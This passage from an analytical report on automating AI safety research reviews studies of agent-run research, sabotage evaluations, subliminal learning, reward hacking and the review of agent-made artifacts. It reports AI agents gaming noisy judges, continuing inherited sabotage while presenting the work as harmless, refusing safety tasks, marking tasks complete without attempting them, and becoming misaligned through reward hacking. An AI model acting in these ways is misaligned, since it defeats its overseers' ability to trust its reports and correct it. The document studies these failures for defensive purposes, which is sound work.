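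That negative result is an example of a faulty finding. The agent tested a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could help. One of the authors called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Even if the experiments were accurate, a company that believed the conclusion would stop looking for a warning system that might exist.

Feedback didn't fix the projects. AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and in fifteen rounds the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of redesigning the experiments. When one outside AI tool recommended accepting some early drafts, both agents cited it in their final reports. The AI reviewers' harshness is hard to interpret, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about these two.

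Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, though, and the agents gave up attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. In five cases a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught each error before the final draft. So an agent can sometimes catch a similar agent's errors, at least when it is told to check and can compare the claim with a record.

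Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they disclose. The researchers repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in its developer's software and saw mostly the same failures, though this agent found a realistic dataset. Stronger models have appeared since, so the result may already be out of date.

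The study supports both sides of the dispute over automation. The agents did badly on these questions, which were normal science in Carlsmith's sense. But experts easily recognised that the work was bad, as his argument and Leike's would predict. The danger that Bowkis and colleagues describe would come from a better paper, because reviewers can easily reject one like this.

### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

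Arcadia Impact's three case studies fall between these extremes, because each run had a score but the scores varied greatly in quality. In each run, four to six Claude agents submitted work to a leaderboard. During check-ins, the researchers copied an agent's conversation partway through and asked the copy what it was trying to do.

In one run, the agents taught a model sets of linked ideas, such as a colour, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing one. The score rose steadily and the researcher thought the run had gone well. The check-ins showed behaviour the researcher hadn't noticed. One agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, another had started optimising for the hidden test, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in the hope of a lucky score. None of this spoiled the overall result.

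In another run, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates, and make the backdoor survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could no longer improve their place on the leaderboard, they built harder tests, used those to improve their methods and solved the problem. Arcadia considers this by far the most successful of the three runs, and a repeat went similarly.

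The remaining task was to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions were spreading among AI safety researchers. A language model scored the drafts. The agents soon realised that its scores were noisy and resubmitted the same text over and over, and after about 150 submissions the post had barely changed. They mostly carried on even after the researchers stepped in and asked for real research. (The task told them which conclusion to reach, and Arcadia thinks this may have encouraged the behaviour.)

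A repeat of the blog-post run used a different Claude model, and its agents came up with the same main piece of evidence without anyone suggesting it: Claude's share of the code changes in a public tool for testing AI systems. Because both runs relied on the same idea, the second did not independently confirm the first.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Having a score was not enough, since the blog-post agents had one too. Good research must also raise the score more than luck does. If a judge's marks for the same text vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 20 identical submissions will on average be marked about 5.6 points too high. An agent would then gain more from resubmitting the same post 20 times than from adding new evidence that improves it by 2 points. Wen and colleagues' agents also exploited luck, but better methods could raise their score far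 more.

The score also has to measure the right thing. Recovering 0.97 of the gap on one dataset was an achievement, but Anthropic wanted a method that works on the models it sells. The backdoor run suggests that agents can sometimes improve on a poor measure. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure designed by agents will spread to all the work that relies on it. A person should therefore examine such measures closely, and reading one new test takes much less time than reading 200 submissions.

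Someone must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have. Kirgis and colleagues used graders who had spent months on the same questions. A company that gives an agent a new question usually has neither a set of correct labels nor an expert who already knows the answer.

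Safety evaluations include some work that is easy to check and some that is hard. An agent can send 2,000 dangerous requests to a model and count the refusals, and a person can check a sample of the count. It is much harder to check an agent's judgement about whether those requests resemble what criminals will ask, or whether the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Chen and colleagues call their safety training comparatively safe to automate because fixes are evaluated with preset benchmarks rather than open-ended human judgement, but people still had to choose the benchmarks.

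Before relying on its reviewers, a company could test how well they recognise wrong answers. It could give agents questions that its own researchers have answered but not published, then pass the agents' reports to reviewers who don't know the answers. If the reviewers accept 3 wrong conclusions out of 20, the company has a rough idea of how many faulty findings get through. Bowkis and colleagues suggest similar experiments using research that people completed after a model's training data ends. The company would need to repeat the test with each new generation of agents, because better writing and more careful experiments could make wrong conclusions harder to spot.

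## Deliberate faults and traits passed on to later models

An agent trying to sabotage its work could exploit the same weaknesses in review that let honest mistakes through, though this doesn't show that any model would try. A model can also harm its successor unintentionally if the training data it writes passes on an unwanted trait.

### Tests for deliberate sabotage

AISI has published two studies of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The earlier one, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company, while another model played its human colleagues and generated the output of its tools. The assistant had to change or monitor a model's behaviour, for instance by writing training data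 to reduce that model's self-preservation. In some scenarios the model to be changed was the assistant itself, which would give it a motive for sabotage if it cared about staying as it was.

An automated grader flagged a small share of the sessions as sabotage. The researchers read a sample of these and judged them all false alarms, usually because the assistant had given sensible reasons for a poor choice. They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models.

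In the later study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues tested four newer Claude models and also found no unprompted sabotage. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) says that current models don't appear to sabotage research on their own, but that some have shown signs of secretly underperforming.

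In a harder test, Kirk and colleagues then gave each model the record of a task in which earlier steps had already begun to undermine the research, and let it continue. This could happen in a real company if one agent takes over another's unfinished work. A good successor would notice the problem and report or fix it.

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
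| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also the most misleading. When the inherited record included reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. According to UK AISI's blog post on the study, the cause is uncertain. A reviewer who saw only the finished work and the agent's description of it would have missed the reasoning about sabotage, so a company should keep the reasoning records of agents that do safety work.

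These results suggest that a company shouldn't count on the next agent in a chain to correct what an earlier one did. The percentages aren't estimates of how often sabotage happens, because the researchers supplied the beginning of it.

### Refusals and unfinished work

In the earlier study, Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. Sometimes they objected to its aim, for example on the grounds that a model should be able to report wrongdoing. Other reasons they gave were that an AI system shouldn't help to train itself and that a change to production models needed proper human approval. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

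Overall, the assistant refused about as often when the model to be changed was another model as when it was the assistant itself. That is mildly reassuring, since refusals driven by self-interest should have been rarer when the change was to another model. Refusals also occurred outside the tests. A researcher at AISI asked Sonnet 4.5 to format text describing the study's scenarios, and it declined because the research involved deception.

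An open refusal does little damage, since someone can reassign the task, but refusal is more of a problem when an agent works unattended. In those scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 frequently marked tasks as complete without attempting them. A company whose software checked only the completion status could believe it had a new safety dataset when it had none.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 hardly ever refused, but Kirk and colleagues report that all four models in the later study sometimes completed only part of a task. If the acceptance test checks for completeness, developers can reject a half-finished dataset without knowing whether reluctance, confusion or a shortage of time caused it.

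### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, so Souly and colleagues counted how often models suggested, without prompting, that they might be in one. They also asked models directly to tell test sessions from real ones.

With reasoning on, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, and Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. AISI found no such mentions from GPT-5, but it couldn't read the model's full reasoning, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5 never made any.

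The simulation was convincing for ordinary programming tasks. The best model could distinguish the simulated results from AISI's real work sessions only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests, even when the tools and colleagues seemed real. Models often cited the unusually sensitive, high-stakes work as the reason.

This may be less damaging than it sounds. Souly and colleagues argue that if real safety research is as sensitive as the simulated tasks, a model will suspect a test there too and should behave the same way. But this holds only if the real and simulated tasks are also similar in other respects, and a more capable model may tell them apart by clues that researchers haven't thought of.

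A small calculation shows how much recognition could hide. Suppose a model sabotages one safety task in 50 when it takes the situation to be real, and never when it suspects a test. The later study had 297 scenarios. If the model suspects a test in nine out of ten of them and does each once, its chance of sabotage in any one scenario is 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2%. The chance that testers see no sabotage at all is

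(1 − 0.002)^297

which is about 55%. The model would pass more often than not, and then sabotage 2% of the real tasks it took to be real.

Opus 4.7 never continued sabotage, but it showed notably more unprompted awareness of being tested, so its perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Models rarely realised that the earlier steps in the continuation test weren't their own.

Pre-release tests have missed serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". (A misaligned model pursues aims its developers didn't intend.) Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour behind those incidents, but these tests help only with a failure it now knows about.

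In red-team studies, including *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* and *Automated researchers can subtly sandbag*, agents have left deliberate faults when instructed to, and reviewers sometimes missed them.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A model can pass on a fault without intending to. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described one way this happens, which they called subliminal learning. A student model trains on data written by a teacher model and acquires one of the teacher's traits, even though the data seem unrelated to that trait.

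van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment:

1. Researchers make a teacher by telling a model that it loves, say, pandas.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers, and a filter removes any answer that contains something other than correctly formatted numbers.
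3. A fresh copy of the original model trains on 10,000 of these answers. It never sees the instruction about pandas.
4. A second copy trains on numbers from a model that had no such instruction, as a control.
5. The researchers ask both copies to name their favourite animal.

The student named the teacher's animal more often for several of the animals, and the effect was larger for some politicians. After training on numbers, a copy of the Qwen model named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

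A person reading the panda teacher's lists of numbers would have had no reason to reject them. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate these numbers from ordinary ones, and it scored 0.53, where guessing gives 0.5. A more powerful detector might do better.

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits more complicated than a harmless preference for an animal can also transfer. In one experiment, the teacher had learned a simple backdoor, answering in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. In another, the researchers altered a teacher so that it always tried to cheat at a computer chess game it couldn't win honestly.

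| Trait | What the student trained on | Student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to everyday requests | 59.8% | 27.3% before training |
| Answering in French after a woman's name | Lists of numbers | 23.5% | 0.0% after a man's name |
| Trying to cheat at chess | Lists of numbers | 58.3% | 10.9% without the training |

The students still performed well below their teachers. In the French and chess experiments, they learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next tokens as well as from text, while letter counting transferred through ordinary text alone. A company can easily get these probabilities from its own models, but someone who downloads a dataset usually has only the text.

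### Why a shared base model matters

In these experiments, the teacher and student come from the same base model, so they started with the same weights. Cloud and colleagues found that the owl preference didn't transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals and also found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction.

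A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why this condition matters. Both weights start at zero. The model's number output is *a* + *b*, and its liking for owls is *b*. Raising *b* to 1 produces a teacher whose number output is also 1. A student that starts with both weights at zero then trains to produce that output. Both weights affect the output equally, so training raises them by the same amount and stops when each is 0.5. The student now matches the teacher's number output and has half its liking for owls, even though it trained only on numbers.

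Suppose instead that the student comes from another company and its number output depends on *a* − *b*. Training it to produce 1 raises *a* to 0.5 and lowers *b* to −0.5, which weakens the student's preference for owls.

The reasoning is similar for real models, which have billions of weights. If the teacher and student start with the same weights, a small training step that makes their outputs more alike tends to move the student's weights towards the teacher's. But this doesn't strengthen every trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured them. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students sometimes pick up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that prefers emerald might produce a student that prefers another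 shade of green. A company that tested a student only for the teacher's known fault could miss a related one.

The condition is very common at AI companies. When a released assistant writes training data for an updated version built on the same base, the two models share their starting weights. If the company pre-trains a new base from scratch, the models don't share starting weights, and the risk should be much lower. But the experiments between Qwen and OLMo used models from different developers, so they don't show whether traits could pass between two bases that one company trained on much the same data.

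### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning doesn't always occur. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost none in Mistral's Ministral model, and a weaker effect when teacher models wrote chess moves instead of numbers. They suggest the vulnerability may be avoidable if researchers can learn what makes Ministral different.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, arguing that the effect comes from LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights. Dubiński and colleagues also used LoRA throughout, so their more worrying results don't rule out the possibility that the effect depends on it.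 Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT models trained through OpenAI's public service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains models, so it may also use LoRA.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait usually appeared only when the opening instructions matched those used in training. One student model named wolves in about 50% of its answers with the original instructions and about 13% with none, compared with 9% for the untrained model. Accidental transfer is therefore less likely to affect users, but testers who use different instructions from the product's may miss a trait that users encounter.

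*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that traits can also pass to a student model through the scores another model gives its answers, even though the student sees nothing the scoring model writes. This worked for some traits and students but not others. Even a company that filtered all its training data would therefore have to consider which models did the scoring.

### Wider misalignment from reward hacking

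A model can also become worse because of what its training rewards. For its November 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. As expected, the model learned to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it also began to consider harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to share its developers' aims.

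When researchers asked this model to help write code for the safety study itself, it produced a deliberately weak tool for detecting misalignment. AISI found no such behaviour in the released models it tested, but here it emerged from training that nobody had designed to produce it. (The researchers did make cheating much easier to learn than it would normally be.)

*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* lists three remedies that worked in Anthropic's study:

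- Preventing the reward hacking. If the scorer can't be fooled, the model never learns that cheating pays.
- Safety training on a wide variety of situations. Ordinary safety training based on human feedback was only a partial fix, because the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned in programming.
- Inoculation prompting. During training, the instructions tell the model that cheating on these tasks is acceptable.

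The last remedy is to give the model permission to cheat. Strict warnings against cheating made the wider misalignment worse. The theory is that a model that cheats against instructions learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules, while one that cheats with permission learns only a trick for passing tests. Anthropic says it uses this method when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that the company fails to detect.

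But inoculation doesn't stop the cheating. A model trained this way may still write code that passes its tests without doing the job, so a company has to fix its scorers anyway.

### Replications in 2026

Attempts to repeat the result with open models have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained four models at AISI. The models consistently learned to reward hack, but the wider misalignment varied a great deal. In one test, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by falsely accusing a human colleague of a violation. One small OLMo model did so in 65% of cases, but its average across all the misalignment tests was only 12.8%. The largest model, GPT-OSS-120B, showed little increase in misalignment when the researchers described the cheats in its instructions.

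Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, got a clearer result with a Llama model of 70 billion weights. They gave it programming problems whose tests were wrong, so that it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, and inoculation prompting brought them back to about the level of models that had never cheated. (They note that Golechha and colleagues had seen no measurable benefit from it.)

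Jose and Stastny then tried to protect a model in advance. They had Claude models write about 56,000 documents, such as invented articles, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. After training on these, the model seemed to believe this, as it spoke well of reward hacking and kept its view in debates. But once it learned to cheat in later training, it became more misaligned than models that learned to cheat without seeing the documents. On a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, the four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs without them.

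This is a warning about training data written by models, because a company that approved the documents on the grounds that the belief had taken hold would have made its model worse. The documents met their specification, and right after training on them the model did well on a broad set of tests of whether it held the belief. One of the three misalignment tests, in which a model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, already showed some harm at that stage. The other two did not, and overall misalignment rose significantly once the model had learned to cheat.

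Remedies can also hide a problem instead of removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined several common remedies, including inoculation prompting. According to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), each gave good results on the standard test, but the misalignment returned when prompts resembled the original training context. Testers should therefore include such prompts, and they need to know what the model was trained on to write them.

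In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model, Hacker-Opus, to reward hack. The version they started from never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so they think reward hacking is a plausible cause of the misalignment behind Anthropic's real incidents. The evidence is only suggestive, since other parts of Claude's training could have contributed. They also warn that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate when a company does large amounts of reinforcement learning.

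Agents that build training environments could make this harder. If an agent writes a thousand environments and 20 of them give full marks for an empty answer, the model trained in them learns to leave answers empty. Anthropic's result suggests that the model might also become less trustworthy on unrelated work, including the data it later writes for its successor. Cheating by AARs was rare and mostly minor, but a company shouldn't reward it in training.

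### Choosing which model writes the data

Subliminal learning is probably a smaller danger than data with visible faults. The experiments used teacher models with one strong trait and student models trained on little besides the teacher's output, while a company mixes data from many sources. The easiest precautions still seem worthwhile.

A company can hold the model that writes training data to the same standard as a model it releases. If an internal model that cheats on programming tests writes arithmetic exercises for a successor with the same base model, the exercises could pass on traits such as cheating even when every sum is correct. Using a model from another family to write the data avoids this particular risk, though its answers may have visible faults.

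Before using a large dataset, a company could also adapt the control in van der Weijden and colleagues' experiment as an acceptance test. It would train one small copy of its model on a sample of the dataset and another on similar data from a generator it trusts, then audit both. If the first copy flatters users or cheats noticeably more often than the second, the company should reject the dataset, even if nobody can find anything wrong in the text. The copies should use the same base model, training method and opening instructions as the planned product, because the effect depends on all three.

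Anthropic cites Tan and colleagues (2025), who found that inoculation prompting can also prevent subliminal transmission. The method requires some idea of which trait to inoculate against, so it suits a generator with a known fault better than one whose faults nobody has found.

A fault in the model that generated a dataset may be found only later, so the dataset's provenance record should name that model and any models that judged the answers.

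## Reviewing and releasing agent-made work

Training a control copy for every dataset or proving every kernel correct takes time, and agents keep producing more artifacts that need such checks. The most detailed record of how review changes as output rises comes from a company that sells customer-service software.

### Twice the code and fewer human reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year by using AI. It counted their pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. The average active developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, AI wrote about 90% of them. After allowing for trends that affected everyone,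 the researchers estimated that AI itself had multiplied the number of pull requests by about 1.46, though they are more confident of the direction of this effect than its size.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many changes, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. AI reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of changes that received | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
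| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the growth in volume suggests that human reviewers commented on about two thirds more changes than before. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

Two measures of quality changed little. Developers merged 85% of proposed changes, down from 91%, and the share of changes that reverted (undid) an earlier one fell slightly. The lack of a jump in reverts is fair evidence that AI didn't suddenly begin to break the product.

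The revert rate is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to notice, because nobody reverts a change until someone has seen the problem and traced it. If twice as many faults got through and people noticed half as large a share of them, the revert rate would stay the same. Developers may also repair a fault instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times, somewhat faster than new features at 2.1 times, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes were for old code or new. They did find that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a feature. The merge rate is even less informative, because lenient reviewers merge more changes.

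The delay matters a great deal in AI development. A team may revert a change within hours if it crashes a web page, but a dataset with no Portuguese in it causes no crash to alert them.

Review practice varies elsewhere. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most changes people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that agents' changes were merged faster than human ones on average, but changes from four of the five agents studied drew more comments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) finds that leading open-source AI projects had fewer human review comments per line as output grew. It also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

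### Counting the faults that escape

The expected number of escaped defects is

volume × fault rate × share missed

Suppose agents make 1,000 artifacts, 2% are faulty, and the checks catch 90% of the faults. Then 2 of the 20 faulty artifacts escape. Now suppose the agents make 3,000 artifacts at the same fault rate, and the overstretched checkers catch only 70% of the faults. Then 18 of the 60 faulty artifacts escape, which is nine times as many as before from three times the volume.

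To get back to 2 escaped defects, the checkers would have to catch nearly 97% of the faults, or the agents would have to make a fault in only one artifact in 450. Halving the agents' fault rate would help, but 9 defects would still escape. So a company can truthfully report that its agents make fewer mistakes than its engineers did, even though its users encounter more than before.

To use the formula, a company has to estimate the share of faults its checkers miss. It can do this by planting known faults. If engineers hide 50 in ordinary work and the checkers find 40, the checkers miss about 20%, or more if real faults are subtler than planted ones. Bodkin and colleagues describe a tougher version from earlier research, called oversight red-teaming, in which a company directs an AI system to subvert its work and sees whether the usual checks catch it.

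### What AI reviewers add

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge. Anthropic ran this reviewer over its past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had all passed the checks in place at the time. If a reviewer caught the same share of defects in the example above, 12 would escape instead of 18.

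The figure doesn't count false alarms, which also use up engineers' time. People wrote the code in which Claude found those bugs, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and may be worse at finding its own mistakes.

Suppose someone asks an agent to remove duplicate conversations from a dataset, and the agent deletes all those that open with the same sentence. A second copy of the same model may well read the request the same way and approve the result. In the table, each reviewer misses 30% of the 60 faulty artifacts. In the last column, 12 of the faults come from a misunderstanding that every reviewer shares, so all of them miss these, and each reviewer also misses one in eight of the other 48.

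| Number of AI reviewers | Defects that escape if errors are independent | Defects that escape if reviewers share a misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | about 5 | about 13 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 12 |

A company can't tell from one reviewer's overall miss rate how much a second reviewer will add, because the second may miss the same faults. It could find out by collecting defects that got past review and running reviewer models from several developers on each one. Faults that all the models miss need a person or an ordinary test program to catch them. Showing the reviewer the original request but not the author's explanation should also help, since a reviewer that sees the explanation might accept it and repeat the author's mistake.

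He and colleagues note that researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers. Their data can't separate the effect of AI review from the effects of other changes at the company, so the flat revert rate doesn't prove that AI reviewers are as good as the people they replaced.

### Limiting output to what people can follow

A company that can't check more could produce less. If it will accept at most 2 escaped defects a month, the formula gives a ceiling of

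2 / (fault rate × share missed)

artifacts. With a fault rate of 2% and checkers who miss 30%, the ceiling is 333. If the checkers improve and miss only 10%, it rises to 1,000. A limit of this kind would give a company in a hurry a reason to invest in review.

Bodkin and colleagues propose limiting output to what people understand. In their comprehension audits, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a new dataset or a change to the training method, and questions the people responsible, who must answer without help from AI. Together, they must thoroughly know the work's design, behaviour and process, and be familiar with the results. They needn't explain why the model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can. If they fail, they must stop work on that piece and hold any release that depends on it until they fix the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its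 authority to release and must withdraw affected releases.

Bodkin and colleagues cite some evidence that this could help. In a 1996 experiment, people who felt accountable for decisions checked automated advice more carefully. In a 2026 randomised study, developers who learned a programming library with AI help understood it less well and got worse at reading and debugging code, without saving significant time on average. Since auditors only sample the work, the added burden should be modest.

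People can understand a piece of work thoroughly and still be wrong about its effects. The OpenAI staff who added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training could presumably have explained the change to an auditor. Audits that check people's understanding are better suited to work that nobody has thought about at all, which becomes more common as volume rises.

Other proposals limit different things. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a government-run project in which oversight requirements grow as AI speeds up the research. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. The proposal leaves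 open who would enforce this. Bodkin and colleagues also mention caps on computing power for capabilities research and a mandatory wait before a new model may do AI research. Neither the cap nor the wait would stop a company from releasing a dataset that nobody there understood, and comprehension audits would not stop it from building a model that is too dangerous to run.

### Steps from request to recall

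People have time to read only some artifacts closely, so a release process should start by ranking artifacts by the harm a fault could do. That depends on how many people the artifact reaches, how badly a fault could hurt them, how soon anyone would notice and whether the company could undo the damage. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 artifacts are high-risk, six of those are faulty, and the AI reviewers miss 1.8 of the six on average. People can closely read 300 artifacts and will catch 80% of the faults in them. On average, about 1.7 serious faults escape if people choose what to read at random, compared with fewer than 0.4 if they read the 300 high-risk artifacts.

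The ranking should depend on what an artifact affects, not on how small the change looks. In 2025, Anthropic's engineers removed an old workaround in what seemed like a cleanup, but the change exposed a bug that garbled Claude's answers.

Before the agent starts, someone else should write the specification and the tests, so that one misreading of the request can't cause errors in both the work and the tests. If a second agent writes the tests, it should see the request but not the finished work. Another team should keep a final test that the agent never sees and log each use. That team should also replace the questions after a few failed attempts, since a hidden test becomes less reliable with repeated use.

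The provenance record should give the agent's version and instructions, the inputs, the models that generated or judged any data, the test results, the name of whoever approved the work, and how much of it that person read. It should also include a hash of every file, which is a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so anyone can confirm that the file in use is the one that passed. A tamper-evident record can still contain a false entry, so the test program, not the agent, should log the results.

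Release then happens in stages, each of which can be reversed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this process for a model built to run for a long time. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't covered. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that follows a whole session. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

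Each stage of a gradual release has to last long enough for faults to surface. Suppose an assistant handles 10 million requests a day, and a fault ruins one answer in 10,000. A release to 1% of users produces about ten ruined answers a day. If one affected user in a hundred complains, the first complaint arrives after about ten days on average. A company that moves to full release after one day will probably not have heard about the fault.

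Complaints also miss whatever users can't see, so the company should keep checking after release. It can recheck a random sample of artifacts that have already passed, but it needs to combine results over several months, because with 18 escaped defects among nearly 3,000 artifacts, a sample of 100 would include one less than half the time. For each defect found, the company can also work out who or what reviewed the artifact and how long the defect went unnoticed. Bodkin and colleagues point out that these figures arrive late but are the only direct evidence on whether people or AI reviewers miss more defects.

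The last step is to trace what the company built on a faulty artifact. Suppose two models were trained on a bad dataset, and one of them has since generated five more datasets. The provenance records list all seven descendants. The company now knows the fault, so it can write a test for it, run the test on all seven, and retrain or withdraw those that fail. Retraining is expensive, and Bodkin and colleagues warn that a flaw may not be detectable once it has spread into a trained model. That is a strong reason to put training data near the top of the ranking.

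### Tool qualification in cars and aircraft

Carmakers and aircraft makers have dealt with a similar problem for decades. A faulty compiler, for example, could put an error into a braking system even if the programmer made none. Under the standards ISO 26262, for road vehicles, and DO-330, for tools used in making aircraft software, a developer can either verify what the tool produces or qualify the tool, which means gathering evidence that the tool can be trusted for that particular use. The evidence has to be stronger when a fault could do more harm.

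ISO 26262 requires developers to assess whether a malfunction in a tool could introduce an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one, and how likely another step is to prevent or catch the malfunction. If a later check would almost certainly catch it, the developer doesn't need to qualify the tool. Otherwise, the developer can qualify it through experience with the tool, an assessment of how its makers built it, tests of the tool itself, or proof that its makers followed a safety standard. For the most serious hazards, the standard recommends the last two over the others.

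DO-330 has five levels of qualification. A tool that writes part of the flight software needs the strictest level if a failure of that software could be catastrophic. A tool that only looks for errors needs a much less strict level, because at worst it misses an existing error. But if a developer uses the tool's results to justify dropping other checks on highly critical software, the tool needs a stricter level.

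That rule fits AI review well. An AI reviewer needs little qualification if a person also reads the code, but considerably more if it replaces that person, as often happened at He and colleagues' company.

Verifying the output also works for AI agents wherever a reliable check exists. If a company uses proof-checking software to check its agents' proofs, as in the *RESOLVE* study, it has to trust the checker, which seldom changes, but hardly needs to trust the agent. This method suits kernels and some code, but it can check only part of what matters in a dataset, such as its format and duplicates, and very little of a research conclusion.

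Qualifying the agent is much harder. Qualification applies to one version of a tool used in one way. A carmaker may keep the same compiler for years, but AI companies replace their agents every few months. Suppose an agent writes 50 datasets a month for four months before a newer model replaces it. Even if careful review found no fault in any of the 200 datasets, the company could be 95% confident only that the fault rate was below about 1.5%. It would then have to start again, because the new agent may make different mistakes. An agent that writes thousands of kernels builds up a useful record much faster.

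A company can speed this up by giving each new agent the same few hundred old jobs, with known pitfalls, before letting it do real work. This would show whether the new agent is worse than the previous one at familiar tasks. The jobs would have to stay out of the training data, which takes some care when the company trains the agent on its own code.

Financial regulators have not yet addressed the problem. Bodkin and colleagues report that the 2026 version of the US guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models leaves out generative and agentic AI, calling it "novel and rapidly evolving".

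### Safety cases for training runs

Checking artifacts one at a time doesn't settle whether a company should start a large training run, which combines thousands of environments with datasets, scorers and programs, many of them made by agents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI's long-term aim is for these documents to be full safety cases, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes are already common in aviation and nuclear power.

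A Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* give the details. Several of them bear on agent-made work:

- Agents and people both review the training data, and agents repair environments that reward cheating.
- The company tracks how often the model recognises a test, and sets thresholds that block the run.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can edit afterwards.
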